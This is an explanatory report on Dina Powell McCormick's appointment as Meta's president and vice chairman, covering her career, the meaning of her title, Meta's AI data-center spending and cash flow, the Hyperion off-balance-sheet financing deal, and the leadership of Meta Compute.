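# Dina Powell McCormick's appointment as president of Meta

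## Who is Dina Powell McCormick, and what did Meta announce?

Dina Powell McCormick is an Egyptian-born American banker and former White House official. Since 12 January 2026 she has been president and vice chairman of Meta Platforms, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta still makes its money from advertising, but it has also become one of the world's largest builders of computing infrastructure for artificial intelligence. It hired Powell McCormick mainly to help finance and build that infrastructure with governments and investors. She had served in two Republican administrations, most recently as a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. Most of her career outside government was at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In October 2026 Meta also put her in charge of external affairs, which covers its dealings with governments, communities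 and the public.

### The announcement

Two texts published on the day of the announcement describe the job slightly differently. In its official statement, Meta wrote that Powell McCormick would join the management team and help guide the company's overall strategy. She would work with the teams that build its computing infrastructure to make sure the investments met Meta's goals and benefited the local economies where it builds. She would also "drive an effort to build new strategic capital partnerships", Meta's term for arrangements in which outside investors help pay for its infrastructure.

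In a separate post, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, said Powell McCormick would be involved in everything the company does but would focus on "partnering with governments and sovereigns" to build, run and finance its AI and infrastructure, according to Axios' *Meta taps Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman*. The official statement lists no duties involving governments. That part of her role comes from Zuckerberg's post, and the press picked it up. The Philadelphia Inquirer included it in the summary at the top of *Dina Powell McCormick, former Trump official and Dave McCormick's wife* (2026). The paper's interest is explained by her husband's position as a senator from Pennsylvania.

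A Meta spokesperson told Axios that Powell McCormick reports to Zuckerberg. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Trump Ally Powell McCormick to Drive AI Buildout* (2026) reported that the position is new and that she belongs to a new group of senior executives responsible for the company's data center projects (Meta calls the organization Meta Compute). Trump congratulated her on social media within minutes.

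Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the terms of her pay. Companies listed in the United States must file an 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, soon after certain important events. Powell McCormick receives a salary of $1 million, a signing bonus of $2 million and a yearly bonus with a target of twice her salary. Most of the package is a grant of Meta stock initially worth $60 million, which she receives in quarterly portions over four years. If she earns the target bonus and the share price stays the same, her pay comes to about $18 million a year, plus the signing bonus. The stock depends only on her staying at the company, not on how much capital she raises.

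### Data centers, gigawatts and the money behind them

A data center is a building, or increasingly a campus of buildings, full of computers that run day and night, along with the equipment that powers and cools them. Older data centers mostly store files and deliver web pages. The ones Meta is building for AI hold huge numbers of specialized chips wired together. Engineers first use the chips to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts text or images well. They then use the chips to run the finished model for users.

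People in the industry usually measure these sites by how much electricity they need, because power is often harder to get than land or even chips. The unit is the gigawatt, or a billion watts, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A gigawatt supplied around the clock would power about 800,000 American homes. At a Washington lunch in April 2026, Powell McCormick said the United States would need "250 gigawatts of power" to build its AI infrastructure, according to Austin's (2026) Fortune profile, *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick to help sell its vision*. All the country's nuclear reactors together can produce a little under 100 gigawatts.

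Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on things it will use for years, as opposed to wages or electricity bills. Meta's capex now goes mostly to data centers, chips and power supply. Cash leaves the company when it pays the builder and the chipmaker, but accountants spread the cost over the years the asset is in use, so reported profit falls only gradually. A company can therefore report large profits while spending cash faster than it would like. Austin reported that, as of May 2026, Meta expected capex of $125 billion to $145 billion for the year. The upper figure equals about 55% of its estimated revenue.

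In Zuckerberg's post, "sovereigns" means states acting as investors. They usually invest through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Several of the largest belong to oil and gas exporters, including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. These funds can commit billions of dollars to a single project and wait a long time for the return, which suits an asset like a data center. Because governments own the funds, an executive who wants their money has to deal with ministers and royal courts as well as fund managers. Someone who has worked in both a White House and a bank is therefore clearly useful to a company seeking that money.

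### Career before Meta

Dina Powell McCormick was born Dina Habib in Cairo and moved to Texas with her parents at the age of four. She studied humanities at the University of Texas at Austin, started in politics as an intern in the state senate, and then worked for elected Republicans. According to PBS's *Former Trump adviser Dina Powell McCormick named Meta president and vice chairman*, she also worked for a time at the Republican National Committee.

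Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends its shareholders before the annual meeting, gives the most exact record of what came next. Powell McCormick joined George W. Bush's White House in 2001, in the office that selects people for government posts, and held its senior job from 2003 to 2005. She then spent two years at the State Department as assistant secretary for educational and cultural affairs under Condoleezza Rice. She speaks Arabic, and much of her work there concerned the Arab world.

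She joined Goldman Sachs in 2007 with no background in finance. Until she joined the Trump administration, her work at the bank was quite different from ordinary deal-making. She was president of its charitable arm, the Goldman Sachs Foundation, and ran the bank's impact investing business, which funds projects meant to do some social good as well as earn a return. She helped build programs such as 10,000 Women and 10,000 Small Businesses, which give entrepreneurs training and access to capital. Meta's official biography features these programs prominently. They are relevant to one part of her current job, co-leading a Meta team for small businesses, but are weaker evidence of whether she can raise tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure.

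She returned to Washington in January 2017 to join Trump's first administration. In March she became deputy national security adviser for strategy, focusing on the Middle East. Austin credits her with a pivotal role in Trump's first foreign trip, which began in Saudi Arabia in May 2017, and notes that she was the only woman at the table in a meeting between Trump and King Salman. She also became a close adviser to Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner, the president's daughter and son-in-law. She left the administration in January 2018.

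Powell McCormick's second period at Goldman, from 2018 to 2023, is the part of her career most like the job at Meta. She sat on the bank's management committee and led its global sovereign investment banking business, which advises governments, their funds and the companies they control on selling shares, borrowing and buying companies. She contributed to Goldman's work on one of the largest share sales ever, the 2019 stock market listing of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

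Meta says Powell McCormick spent 16 years at Goldman "as a partner in senior leadership roles". This is slightly overstated, because the 16 years run from 2007 to 2023 and include her year in the White House, and she became a partner only in 2010. The five years she spent running the business with state clients are more relevant.

In May 2023 she moved to BDT & MSD Partners, a merchant bank (a firm that advises companies and invests in them). She was its vice chair, president and head of global client services until January 2026. Gregg Lemkau, the firm's co-chief executive, told Axios that she would stay on as a member of its advisory board. As of April 2026 she was also a director of the oil company Exxon Mobil.

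People who know her speak mostly about her contacts. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told Axios that she "has more or better relationships than many big finance CEOs", and a former colleague at the April lunch told Austin they knew nobody with a bigger network. Both sources are friendly to her, and a wide network does not guarantee deals. But their praise fits the duties in the announcement, nearly all of which involve bringing in other parties. Axios also noted that Powell McCormick has no background in advertising, which is still Meta's core source of revenue.

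### Eight months on the board

Powell McCormick had already served on Meta's board of directors. Meta (2025) announced her election on 11 April 2025, along with that of Patrick Collison, the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and both joined the board on 15 April. Zuckerberg praised her record in economic development and in supporting entrepreneurs, and said that this perspective would be valuable to the businesses that rely on Meta's services. He did not mention data centers, and his reasons were quite different from the ones he gave nine months later.

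She resigned on 19 December 2025, effective immediately. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) disclosed the resignation in one sentence and gave no reason. Meta reported it under paragraph (b) of the relevant item, which means it was not reporting a disagreement. The regulator's rules reserve paragraph (a) for directors who leave over a disagreement with the company or whom shareholders remove for cause.

On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta Board Member Powell McCormick Resigns After Eight Months* (2025) quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that she was considering an advisory role focused on investments and strategic counsel, and that Meta was not expected to fill her seat. Meta confirmed the advisory role in its January filing, which described her as an external adviser to the company from December until she started as president. She took the new job 24 days after leaving the board. Neither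 filing gives a date for the negotiations, so it is unclear whether the two sides had already settled on the bigger job in December, though the advisory work that Bloomberg's source described looks a lot like it.

She was therefore a director for eight months and four days. Some profiles overstate this. Austin writes that she joined Meta full-time "after a year on its board", and Fortune's *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick* (2026), a shorter item published two days later, gives the same figure. The mistake is small, but it makes her look more experienced in overseeing the company than she was.

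### What "president and vice chairman" means

Powell McCormick is not on Meta's board, although her title includes "vice chairman." At many companies the vice chairman is the deputy head of the board, and some reports on the appointment wrongly assumed that she had returned to Meta's board or had never left it.

Meta's filings consistently present Powell McCormick as an executive, not a board member. In January the company reported her appointment in the paragraph for new officers, did not mention an election to the board, and called her vice chairman "of the Company". In its April proxy statement, Meta nominated twelve sitting directors for election at the annual meeting. She was not among them, and the statement listed her under executive officers. In the shareholder letter at the front, Zuckerberg thanked her for her service on the board and added that she was now a member of the management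 team. In July 2026, Meta's *Leadership and Governance* investor page also listed her under management and not among the directors.

Meta's board also has no vice chairman position. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) provide for two leading roles, a chairperson and a lead independent director. Zuckerberg is the chairperson. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary, is the lead independent director and runs board meetings when Zuckerberg is absent. The title makes more sense as one borrowed from banking, where "vice chairman" is a common rank for senior people who look after important clients and need not be directors. Powell McCormick had held a similar title at BDT & MSD.

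Meta's guidelines did not require her to give up her board seat. They say a majority of directors should be independent, which would easily have been the case with her on the board, and they allow directors to be employees, as Zuckerberg is. Under the same guidelines, the board reviews significant transactions and, where appropriate, approves them. Because she left the board, Powell McCormick can negotiate a large financing and argue for it, but she cannot vote on it.

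Sean Parker, who had earlier co-founded the music-sharing service Napster, became president of Facebook in 2004, when it was a few months old, and left the following year. Some accounts call Powell McCormick the first president in Meta's history, but that seems wrong, since Meta is the same company under a newer name.

It is also not quite right to call her the first president since Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, was Meta's president of global affairs from 2022 until early 2025, a title that covered only policy and communications. But in the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2024), a routine form for companies registered in the state, Meta listed "Nicholas Clegg" simply as "President". Katherine Kelly, the corporate secretary who signed the filings on Powell McCormick's resignation and appointment, also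 signed this form. The form is weak evidence, though, because apart from the directors it lists only a president, a treasurer and a secretary, and whoever completed it may just have shortened Clegg's title to fit.

Meta's bylaws in 2019 automatically made the chief executive president as well, unless the board gave the office to somebody else. On that reading, the company always had a president, and for long periods it was Zuckerberg. The board restated the bylaws in September 2024. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) describes changes mainly to shareholder nominations and meetings and does not mention the president's office.

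The combination of title and duties does seem to be new. Powell McCormick's title of president isn't restricted to a limited field, as Clegg's was. Zuckerberg described her remit as all of Meta's work, and she also has a specific assignment to find capital. Bloomberg's "newly created" is a fair description of that job, even though the title is almost as old as the company.

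## Why does Meta need outside money for AI?

Meta made an operating profit of $83.3 billion on revenue of $201 billion in 2025, a margin of 41%, according to its annual results published in January (Meta, 2026). For years it had more cash than it could use, and it spent $30.1 billion in 2024 and $26.2 billion in 2025 buying back shares. But by the summer of 2026, capital spending took nearly all the cash the business produced.

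The strain on Meta's finances is easiest to see in its free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus capex. (Meta's capex figure includes what it pays off on finance leases, which work much like buying in installments.) In 2025, operations brought in $115.8 billion and capex took $72.2 billion, leaving $43.6 billion. Capex reduces profit much more slowly, because companies deduct the cost of such assets gradually, as depreciation. In the first half of 2026, Meta spent $50.9 billion on capex but deducted only $12.4 billion for depreciation, according to the second-quarter results from Meta (2026).

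Meta's first response was to stop buying back its own shares. It bought none in the last quarter of 2025 or the first half of 2026. That frees about $26 billion a year compared with 2025, but capital spending will probably rise by about $68 billion in 2026.

### How the 2026 budget grew

On 28 January, sixteen days after announcing Powell McCormick's appointment, Meta gave investors its first forecast of capital spending for 2026, a range of $115 billion to $135 billion. It attributed the increase from 2025 to its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and to its core business. Investors didn't seem to mind, and the shares rose by about 10% the next day.

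In April, with its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion, mainly because it expected to pay more for components and, to a lesser extent, because of extra data center costs for capacity in later years. Much of the increase therefore covered higher prices for the same equipment rather than additional computing power. Meta's shares fell 9%, Austin reported, although revenue had just grown 33%, faster than in any quarter of the previous year.

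In July Meta raised the bottom of its spending guidance to $130 billion and left the top at $145 billion. *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026) mistakenly describes this as a rise from $130 billion to $145 billion. In October Meta raised the bottom again, to $135 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Over the year, the midpoint of the guidance rose from $125 billion to $140 billion, almost twice what Meta spent in 2025.

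The quarterly results, in billions of dollars, come from Meta's releases, except that the cash figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Gerut:

| Quarter | Revenue | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex guidance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 59.9 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 115–135 |
| Q1 2026 | 56.3 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 125–145 |
| Q2 2026 | 60.8 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 130–145 |
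| Q3 2026 | 64.6 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

Revenue kept growing, but cash from operations stayed at about $32 billion a quarter through 2026, and capital spending exceeded it in the third quarter. Net profit is a poor guide to these quarters because of large one-off items. The first quarter's $26.8 billion includes a tax benefit of $8 billion. The third quarter's $9.9 billion is after a charge of about $9.9 billion for a settlement with state attorneys general over the safety of young users. Without that charge, third-quarter operating profit would have been $22.9 billion instead of the $13 billion that Meta (2026) reported.

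Cash should be much tighter in the fourth quarter. Third-quarter capex was well below the $41 billion that investors expected, according to The Straits Times, but Meta didn't lower its forecast for the year, so it seems to have only postponed the spending. It had spent $85.8 billion by the end of September and must spend another $49 billion to $59 billion by the end of December to stay within its forecast range. Even if operations brought in $40 billion, more than in any quarter in the table, Meta would fall $9 billion to $19 billion short.

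Meta's share price in October is hard to interpret. Gerut reported that the shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading on 21 October, just after the results. In *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, Moadel (2026) reports that they were down 3% by the next morning and blames the spending outlook. Later that day they were down about 7%. El Español's *Meta se desploma un 7% en bolsa tras presentar resultados* (2026) links the fall both to the results and to a $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal.

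Neither the penalty nor the new capex range quite explains the fall in Meta's shares. News of the penalty broke hours before the results, and investors already knew the new range when they bid the shares up that evening. On 22 October, a new filing listed Meta's future spending commitments, mostly for computing power and data center leases, which were well above the level reported in July. That may have unsettled investors more than a small change to the bottom of the capex range, though technology shares in general also fell by about 2% that morning.

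### Cash in hand and debt

At the end of June 2026, Meta still held $90.3 billion in cash and securities that it could sell quickly, but it had borrowed to build up that reserve. Meta (2025) reported $44.5 billion of cash and securities at the end of September 2025. The company then raised $29.9 billion by selling bonds in the last quarter of that year and another $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

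Meta's long-term debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of 2024 to $58.7 billion a year later and $83.7 billion in June 2026. Over the same eighteen months, the amount by which its cash exceeded its debt fell from $49 billion to less than $7 billion.

Legal costs add to the pressure. Gerut put the total cost of the settlement with the states at about $18 billion over a decade, depending on whether TikTok and YouTube cooperate. Meta plans to appeal the New Mexico penalty, but if it loses, the bill would take more than a quarter of the June reserve.

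Meta is also moving money away from Reality Labs, its virtual reality and smart glasses business. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports a forecast that the division will lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. The saving of $3 billion to $4 billion would cover about ten days of capex at the 2026 rate.

### Does capex really take 55% of revenue?

Austin's Fortune profile gives no revenue estimate, but it prints the 55% directly below the $145 billion top of the April range, which suggests that the percentage is based on that figure. If capex of $145 billion is 55% of revenue, revenue would be about $264 billion, 31% more than in 2025. If Fortune instead used the midpoint of the April range, $135 billion, revenue would be about $245 billion, a rise of 22%. Both revenue figures were plausible in May.

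Meta took in $181.7 billion in the first nine months of the year and, as of October, expected another $73 billion to $76 billion in the fourth quarter, for a total of about $256 billion. The midpoint of its new capex range, $140 billion, is 55% of that total, and the two ends of the range are 53% and 57%.

By the same calculation, capex was 24% of revenue in 2024 and 36% in 2025. A company with a 41% operating margin can cover capex of 24% of revenue from its operating profit and still buy back shares, but it can't cover 55%.

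### The plans beyond 2026

Meta could cover its AI spending from its reserves if that spending peaked in 2026, but its plans run well past that year. In January Zuckerberg said that Meta intended to build tens of gigawatts of computing capacity this decade and hundreds over time. Each gigawatt costs tens of billions of dollars, according to du Bus's *Om de AI-race te winnen, opent Meta zijn deuren voor Wall Street*, a Dutch-language account of Financial Times reporting. Twenty gigawatts at $40 billion each, for example, would cost $800 billion, about eighteen times Meta's free cash flow in 2025.

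Meta has also said it plans to spend up to $600 billion in the United States by 2028. When it set out this commitment in November 2025, it said the money would cover AI technology, infrastructure and a larger workforce. The total therefore includes costs such as hiring, though press accounts often treat it as the cost of Meta's data centers.

If the full $600 billion were capex between 2026 and 2028, Meta would need to spend $230 billion in each of the last two years, after spending $140 billion in 2026. That yearly amount is about 90% of its 2026 revenue. If the sum instead covers everything Meta spends in the United States, the company might reach it without any growth. Its worldwide running costs and capex for 2026 come to roughly $290 billion, excluding depreciation to avoid counting the same buildings twice. If about 70% of that is spent in the United States, the total would reach $600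 billion in three years at the same rate. The $600 billion figure is therefore weak evidence of how much Meta must raise for data centers, and the gigawatts and yearly guidance are better evidence.

Meta's competitors are making similar plans. Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global's Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts, expects technology companies to spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $404 billion in 2025. Gerut, who reported these figures, also quoted Otto as saying that investors still want to know how Meta's spending will produce returns for shareholders. The boom directly affects Meta's costs because so many companies are bidding for the same chips. They will also increasingly approach the same lenders.

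### No tenants to share the bill

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can answer Otto's question more easily than Meta can because they run cloud businesses, which rent computing capacity to other companies. Customers pay for part of each data center, often under multi-year contracts, and if the company needs less capacity itself, it can rent out the rest. Meta began 2026 without such a business, though it has since explored selling computing capacity. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201 billion of revenue in 2025. The share was about the same in the third quarter of 2026, at $63.1 billion of $64.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

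Meta buys cloud services from other companies. In January it listed this spending among the infrastructure costs it expected to drive most of its expense growth in 2026.

Zuckerberg says AI already pays for itself through advertising. Better recommendations keep people in the apps for longer, and better targeting makes each ad worth more. The third-quarter figures are consistent with this. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. In the first half of 2026, its advertising revenue rose by $26.4 billion from a year earlier, while its capital spending rose by about $20 billion.

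That comparison is too favorable to Meta, though. Some of the growth would have come without new data centers, and nobody outside the company can tell how much. Costs rose by $23.6 billion over the same period, so operating profit rose by only $3.7 billion. Meta has also yet to record most of the depreciation on the new equipment.

New products might help. Zuckerberg said in October that Muse, Meta's AI assistant, had reached 10 million users in six weeks. But Moadel points out that Muse uses a lot of computing power and has to bring in much more revenue before it makes a profit. For now, a lender assessing how Meta will repay a loan for an AI data center has to look mainly at its ad business.

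### Cash, bonds or a landlord

Meta can pay for a data center in three main ways. The simplest is cash, which lets Meta own the site outright without paying interest or consulting anyone. Cash is limited by what the business brings in, and Meta's spending passed that limit in the third quarter of 2026.

Corporate bonds are loans that a company takes from many investors at once. Meta promises to pay interest and return the money on a fixed date, and the whole company is liable for the debt, whatever happens to the data center. Because Meta earns so much, investors lend to it at low interest rates. The debt also appears on its balance sheet, the list of what a company owns and owes, where shareholders, lenders and rating agencies can see it. Meta can afford to borrow more this way. Its debt in June 2026 was about equal to one year's operating profit, and at an interest rate of 5% it would cost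 roughly $4 billion a year. But the debt has nearly tripled in eighteen months, and few companies can keep borrowing at that pace for long without paying more for each new loan.

The third way is to let somebody else own most of the site. Meta and an investment firm set up a joint venture, a separate company that they both own. The venture pays for the data center and leases it to Meta. Most of the money comes from the investment firm and its lenders. If the accounting rules allow Meta to treat the venture as somebody else's company, the borrowing stays off Meta's balance sheet. Du Bus lists this off-balance-sheet financing among the methods that Meta has been studying with Wall Street.

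(Meta could also sell new shares. In October it announced a class of stock without voting rights, which The Straits Times presents as a way to raise more money for AI. Giving one new share to every existing shareholder, as Meta plans to do first, brings in nothing by itself.)

### How the Hyperion deal works

In October 2025, before it created Powell McCormick's job, Meta agreed to a $27 billion joint venture with Blue Owl, a New York investment firm. The deal was for Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project, in rural Richland Parish in northeastern Louisiana.

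Meta had begun to build on the site before the deal, and it transferred the land and the unfinished buildings to the joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture and Meta kept 20%, and each agreed to pay its share of the development costs. The $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lasting equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Meta has to pay separately for the chips, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

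Blue Owl's funds initially paid about $7 billion into the venture. Meta took out about $3 billion, partly as repayment for what it had already built. Its 2025 cash flow statement lists a $2.6 billion distribution from the venture. So the deal first gave Meta cash for a data center it intended to keep using.

A company on Blue Owl's side of the deal, not Meta, borrowed most of the money by selling bonds to investors. The bond manager Pimco bought the largest part. These investors can't demand repayment from Meta as holders of Meta's own bonds can. They depend on income from the site, which has only one tenant.

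Meta will lease the entire campus once it is ready, initially for only four years, with options to extend. Meta didn't disclose the rent when it announced the deal, but over time the rent has to cover the interest and repayments on the bonds and leave a profit for the owners. Meta owns a fifth of the venture, so it gets some of that profit back.

A four-year lease is short for a building that investors expect to pay off over more than two decades. Few people would lend on those terms without further protection, so Meta provided a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay the venture the difference, up to a cap.

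### A simplified example

Round numbers make the effect on Meta's accounts easier to see. They are invented and only resemble Hyperion in outline.

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion. Outside investors put in $8 billion, most of it borrowed, and Meta puts in $2 billion. Meta rents the campus for $900 million a year on a four-year lease that it can renew. It also guarantees that the campus will be worth at least $8 billion if Meta leaves.

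If Meta had built the campus with its own bonds, its balance sheet would show $10 billion of debt. With the lease, Meta records nothing for the rent until it moves in, when it records the present value of the rent it expects to pay. At an interest rate of 6%, that value is $3.1 billion for four years of rent. If accountants judged Meta reasonably certain to stay for twenty years, the liability would be $10.3 billion, even though the building and the yearly rent would be the same.

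If demand for AI disappoints and Meta leaves after four years, it will have paid $3.6 billion in rent. If the best offer for the campus is then $5 billion, Meta owes another $3 billion under the guarantee, bringing its total for four years' use to $6.6 billion, not counting any loss on its own stake. If the best offer is $9 billion, Meta owes nothing more. The guarantee costs Meta money only when data centers have lost value, and its other AI investments will probably be doing badly then too.

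### Shared risk or hidden debt?

Supporters of such deals say the risk goes to people who are willing to bear it. Nobody knows how much computing power Meta will need in ten years, and du Bus lists the difficulty of predicting demand among the main dangers of Meta's strategy. A lease gives Meta the right to change its plans. The guarantee is capped and ends after 16 years, and beyond those limits the owners bear most of any loss. Insurers and pension funds get an investment suited to their need for steady income over decades. Meta saves its cash and its capacity to issue bonds for things that are harder to finance from outside, such as chips.

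Critics reply that Meta has kept most of the risk and removed only the debt from its balance sheet. They make two arguments, both based on accounting rules.

American accounting rules require a company to include another entity's debts in its own accounts if it directs the activities that matter most to that entity's finances and stands to bear a significant part of the gains or losses. Meta is the only tenant at Hyperion, oversees the construction and guarantees the value of the campus. It nevertheless leaves the venture's borrowing out of its accounts, which makes sense only if Blue Owl, the majority owner, directs the activities that matter most. Meta's long-term debt rose by $29.9 billion in 2025, exactly what it raised from its own bonds that year, so none of the Hyperion borrowing is included.

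The other argument, which seems stronger, is about consistency. Meta must judge that it is not reasonably certain to renew the lease in order to record only four years of rent, and that it probably won't have to pay the guarantee in order to record nothing for it. Each judgment is reasonable alone, but together they imply that Meta may well abandon a giant campus designed for its own use and that the campus would keep its value anyway. That could happen if another AI company wanted the space, but if demand were that strong, Meta would presumably want it too. In Meta's defense, "reasonably certain" is a strict standard, and a company that thinks it will probably stay may still not meet it.

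The rating agency S&P rated the Hyperion bonds A+, one step below Meta itself. A half-built campus in rural Louisiana with a four-year lease wouldn't earn that rating on its own, so S&P was evidently relying on Meta. The critics are therefore largely right that, in economic terms, this is close to being Meta's debt. The bonds also pay more interest than Meta's own, so Meta is paying extra, through its rent, for flexibility and less debt on its balance sheet.

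"Hidden" is too strong a word, however, because Meta announced the ownership shares, the length of the lease and the guarantee on the day of the deal, and any lender can add the $27 billion back to Meta's debt. That would raise its long-term debt at the end of 2025 from $59 billion to about $86 billion, still only slightly more than a year's operating profit. One deal like Hyperion doesn't threaten Meta, but ten could, and investors would have to look for them in the notes on leases and commitments, where Meta reported the large increase in October 2026.

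## What does the president of Meta do?

Powell McCormick is one of the two leaders of Meta Compute, the organization that plans, builds and finances Meta's AI infrastructure. She is now largely responsible for finding investors, winning over state governments and agreeing on terms for deals like Hyperion. Since October 2026 she has also been taking over external affairs. Her job is narrower than her title suggests, because she does not run Meta's apps, advertising business or AI research.

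### How Meta Compute divides the work

Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute on Facebook on 12 January, soon after Meta made her appointment public. According to Fortune (2026), the initiative is meant to secure the computing power Meta needs to develop "superintelligence", a loose term for AI that far exceeds human abilities. Meta already had a large infrastructure department, but Zuckerberg wrote that the way Meta builds and pays for its data centers would become "a strategic advantage", which Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026) interpreted as an advantage over the other big technology companies.

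Zuckerberg put two executives in charge. Santosh Janardhan, who came from Google in 2009, kept responsibility for the technical side, which covered the design of the data centers, their software, Meta's custom chips, and the daily work of building and running the sites. Zuckerberg gave Daniel Gross a new group for long-term planning. Gross had joined Meta the previous summer and had co-founded the startup Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Zuckerberg's list of the group's tasks, quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Picks Former White House Advisor to Drive AI Projects*, includes capacity strategy, supplier partnerships and "business modeling". Powell McCormick was to bring in governments and state investors.

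As a simplified example, suppose Meta expects to need another gigawatt in 2030. Gross's group estimates the demand and reserves chips and other equipment years ahead. Powell McCormick looks for investors and negotiates with the governments involved. The engineers design, build and run the campus. Each of them depends on the others, because an investor will want to know how long Meta expects to stay, which depends on Gross's forecast, and what the campus would be worth to another tenant, which depends partly on the engineers' design. If the forecast is wrong, the terms Powell McCormick negotiated determine how much Meta has to pay to leave.

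Her financing work also overlaps with the finance department's. Susan Li had been chief financial officer since 2022, and Meta agreed to the Hyperion deal while Powell McCormick was still an outside director. Meta said in January that she would look for "innovative ways to expand our long-term investment capacity", which suggests new kinds of partnership. Ordinary bonds and budgets presumably stay with the chief financial officer.

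The search for capital has since become more urgent. In late October the rating agency S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA- credit rating from stable to negative, citing negative free cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Janardhan to Support Meta's Infrastructure Handover Through Q1 2027* (2026). A negative outlook means the agency may lower the rating, which would probably make new borrowing more expensive.

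### Who leads Meta Compute now?

Meta said in its January statement that Powell McCormick would work alongside the infrastructure teams, but she was not originally one of the heads of Meta Compute. Mann wrote in *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* that Janardhan and Gross were the two co-heads and that both had begun to report directly to Zuckerberg. Powell McCormick therefore had no authority over either of them.

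By late May, Austin described her as co-leading the organization. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, wrote in October that she was co-heading it. Neither gives a date or reason for the change. It may have been gradual, since Bloomberg had counted her among the executives responsible for data centers from the first day. Rudl (2026), in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, describes her main task as coordinating and driving the whole expansion of AI infrastructure. That is much broader than the role Zuckerberg outlined in January and probably overstates her control over the engineering.

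Janardhan is stepping down. In a November memo obtained by CNBC, he told staff that it was "time for Dave to take the lead", referring to Dave Brown, who had joined Meta in July from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Janardhan becomes an adviser to Meta Compute and will help with the handover through the first quarter of 2027. Quasim (2026), in *Meta's Indian American infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan to step down*, reports that he will leave the company that year.

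Gross is still at Meta Compute, but his current duties are less certain. EconoTimes, relaying CNBC's report, says that Powell McCormick leads Meta Compute "with technical leader Daniel Gross". The label is odd, because Zuckerberg had given the technical work to Janardhan and the planning to Gross. Gross may have taken on more of the engineering, but "technical leader" is more likely shorthand to distinguish him from Powell McCormick, a former banker. Brown, not Gross, is taking over the data centers.

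EconoTimes describes Brown as overseeing infrastructure within an organization that Powell McCormick and Gross lead. This suggests that he ranks below them, though the article doesn't say whom he reports to. If he does, Meta Compute's leaders no longer include the person in charge of its engineering, as they did when Janardhan held that job. Powell McCormick, one of the two leaders, is a financier who has been a Meta executive for less than a year. The arrangement seems reasonable if money, power and permits now limit Meta more than engineering does, but it makes her more dependent on Brown's judgment.

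Brown's background could also help Powell McCormick with investors. He led computing and AI services at Amazon's cloud division, and GeekWire linked his hiring to Meta's interest in having its own cloud business. Zuckerberg told shareholders in May that companies regularly asked to pay for Meta's AI models or its spare computing capacity. Such customers would reassure investors who worry about having Meta as the only tenant.

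### Working for Zuckerberg

Powell McCormick's vaguest duty is to help Zuckerberg with what Allen calls "strategic priorities". She sits on Meta's management committee. According to Allen, she spends most of her time at the headquarters in Menlo Park, California, though much of her press coverage shows her in Washington.

How Zuckerberg spends his time explains some of the job. According to Semafor's *Zuckerberg has ‘moved his desk’ to the AI lab, Meta president says* (2026), Powell McCormick said in an interview at a conference in Washington on 14 April that he had moved his desk into the AI lab and was "coding all day long". She was probably exaggerating a little, but a chief executive who spends much of his day with programmers needs someone else to meet bankers and officials, someone senior enough that they don't feel slighted.

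The headline of Bloomberg's September profile of Powell McCormick ended "Meet the Adviser Who Handles the Details". "Adviser" is a strange word for a company's president, but it fits how her job has worked. Much of her influence seems to come from Zuckerberg's trust, not from the size of any department she runs. She can therefore get involved in almost anything, but her job could shrink quickly if he changed his mind.

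Powell McCormick was already speaking for Meta on subjects far from data centers six months before the company gave her responsibility for external affairs. At the April conference, the interviewer asked her about verdicts that held Meta liable for harm to teenagers' mental health, a question that a policy chief or a lawyer would normally answer. She said that the company respectfully disagreed and would appeal, and that she had seen how seriously its leaders took the problem.

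### The small-business program

Powell McCormick is also responsible for an initiative to help small businesses adopt AI. Austin reports that 200 million small-business owners already use Meta's platforms, so the company's task is to persuade existing users to use its AI tools as well. At the Washington lunch in April, Powell McCormick interviewed the chief executive of a small cement company that uses the tools.

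The program resembles her work on 10,000 Small Businesses at Goldman Sachs, but Meta has a more direct commercial interest in it. Small businesses buy advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and they may spend more if AI makes it easier to produce ads or answer customers' messages. The program is the part of her job closest to the advertising business.

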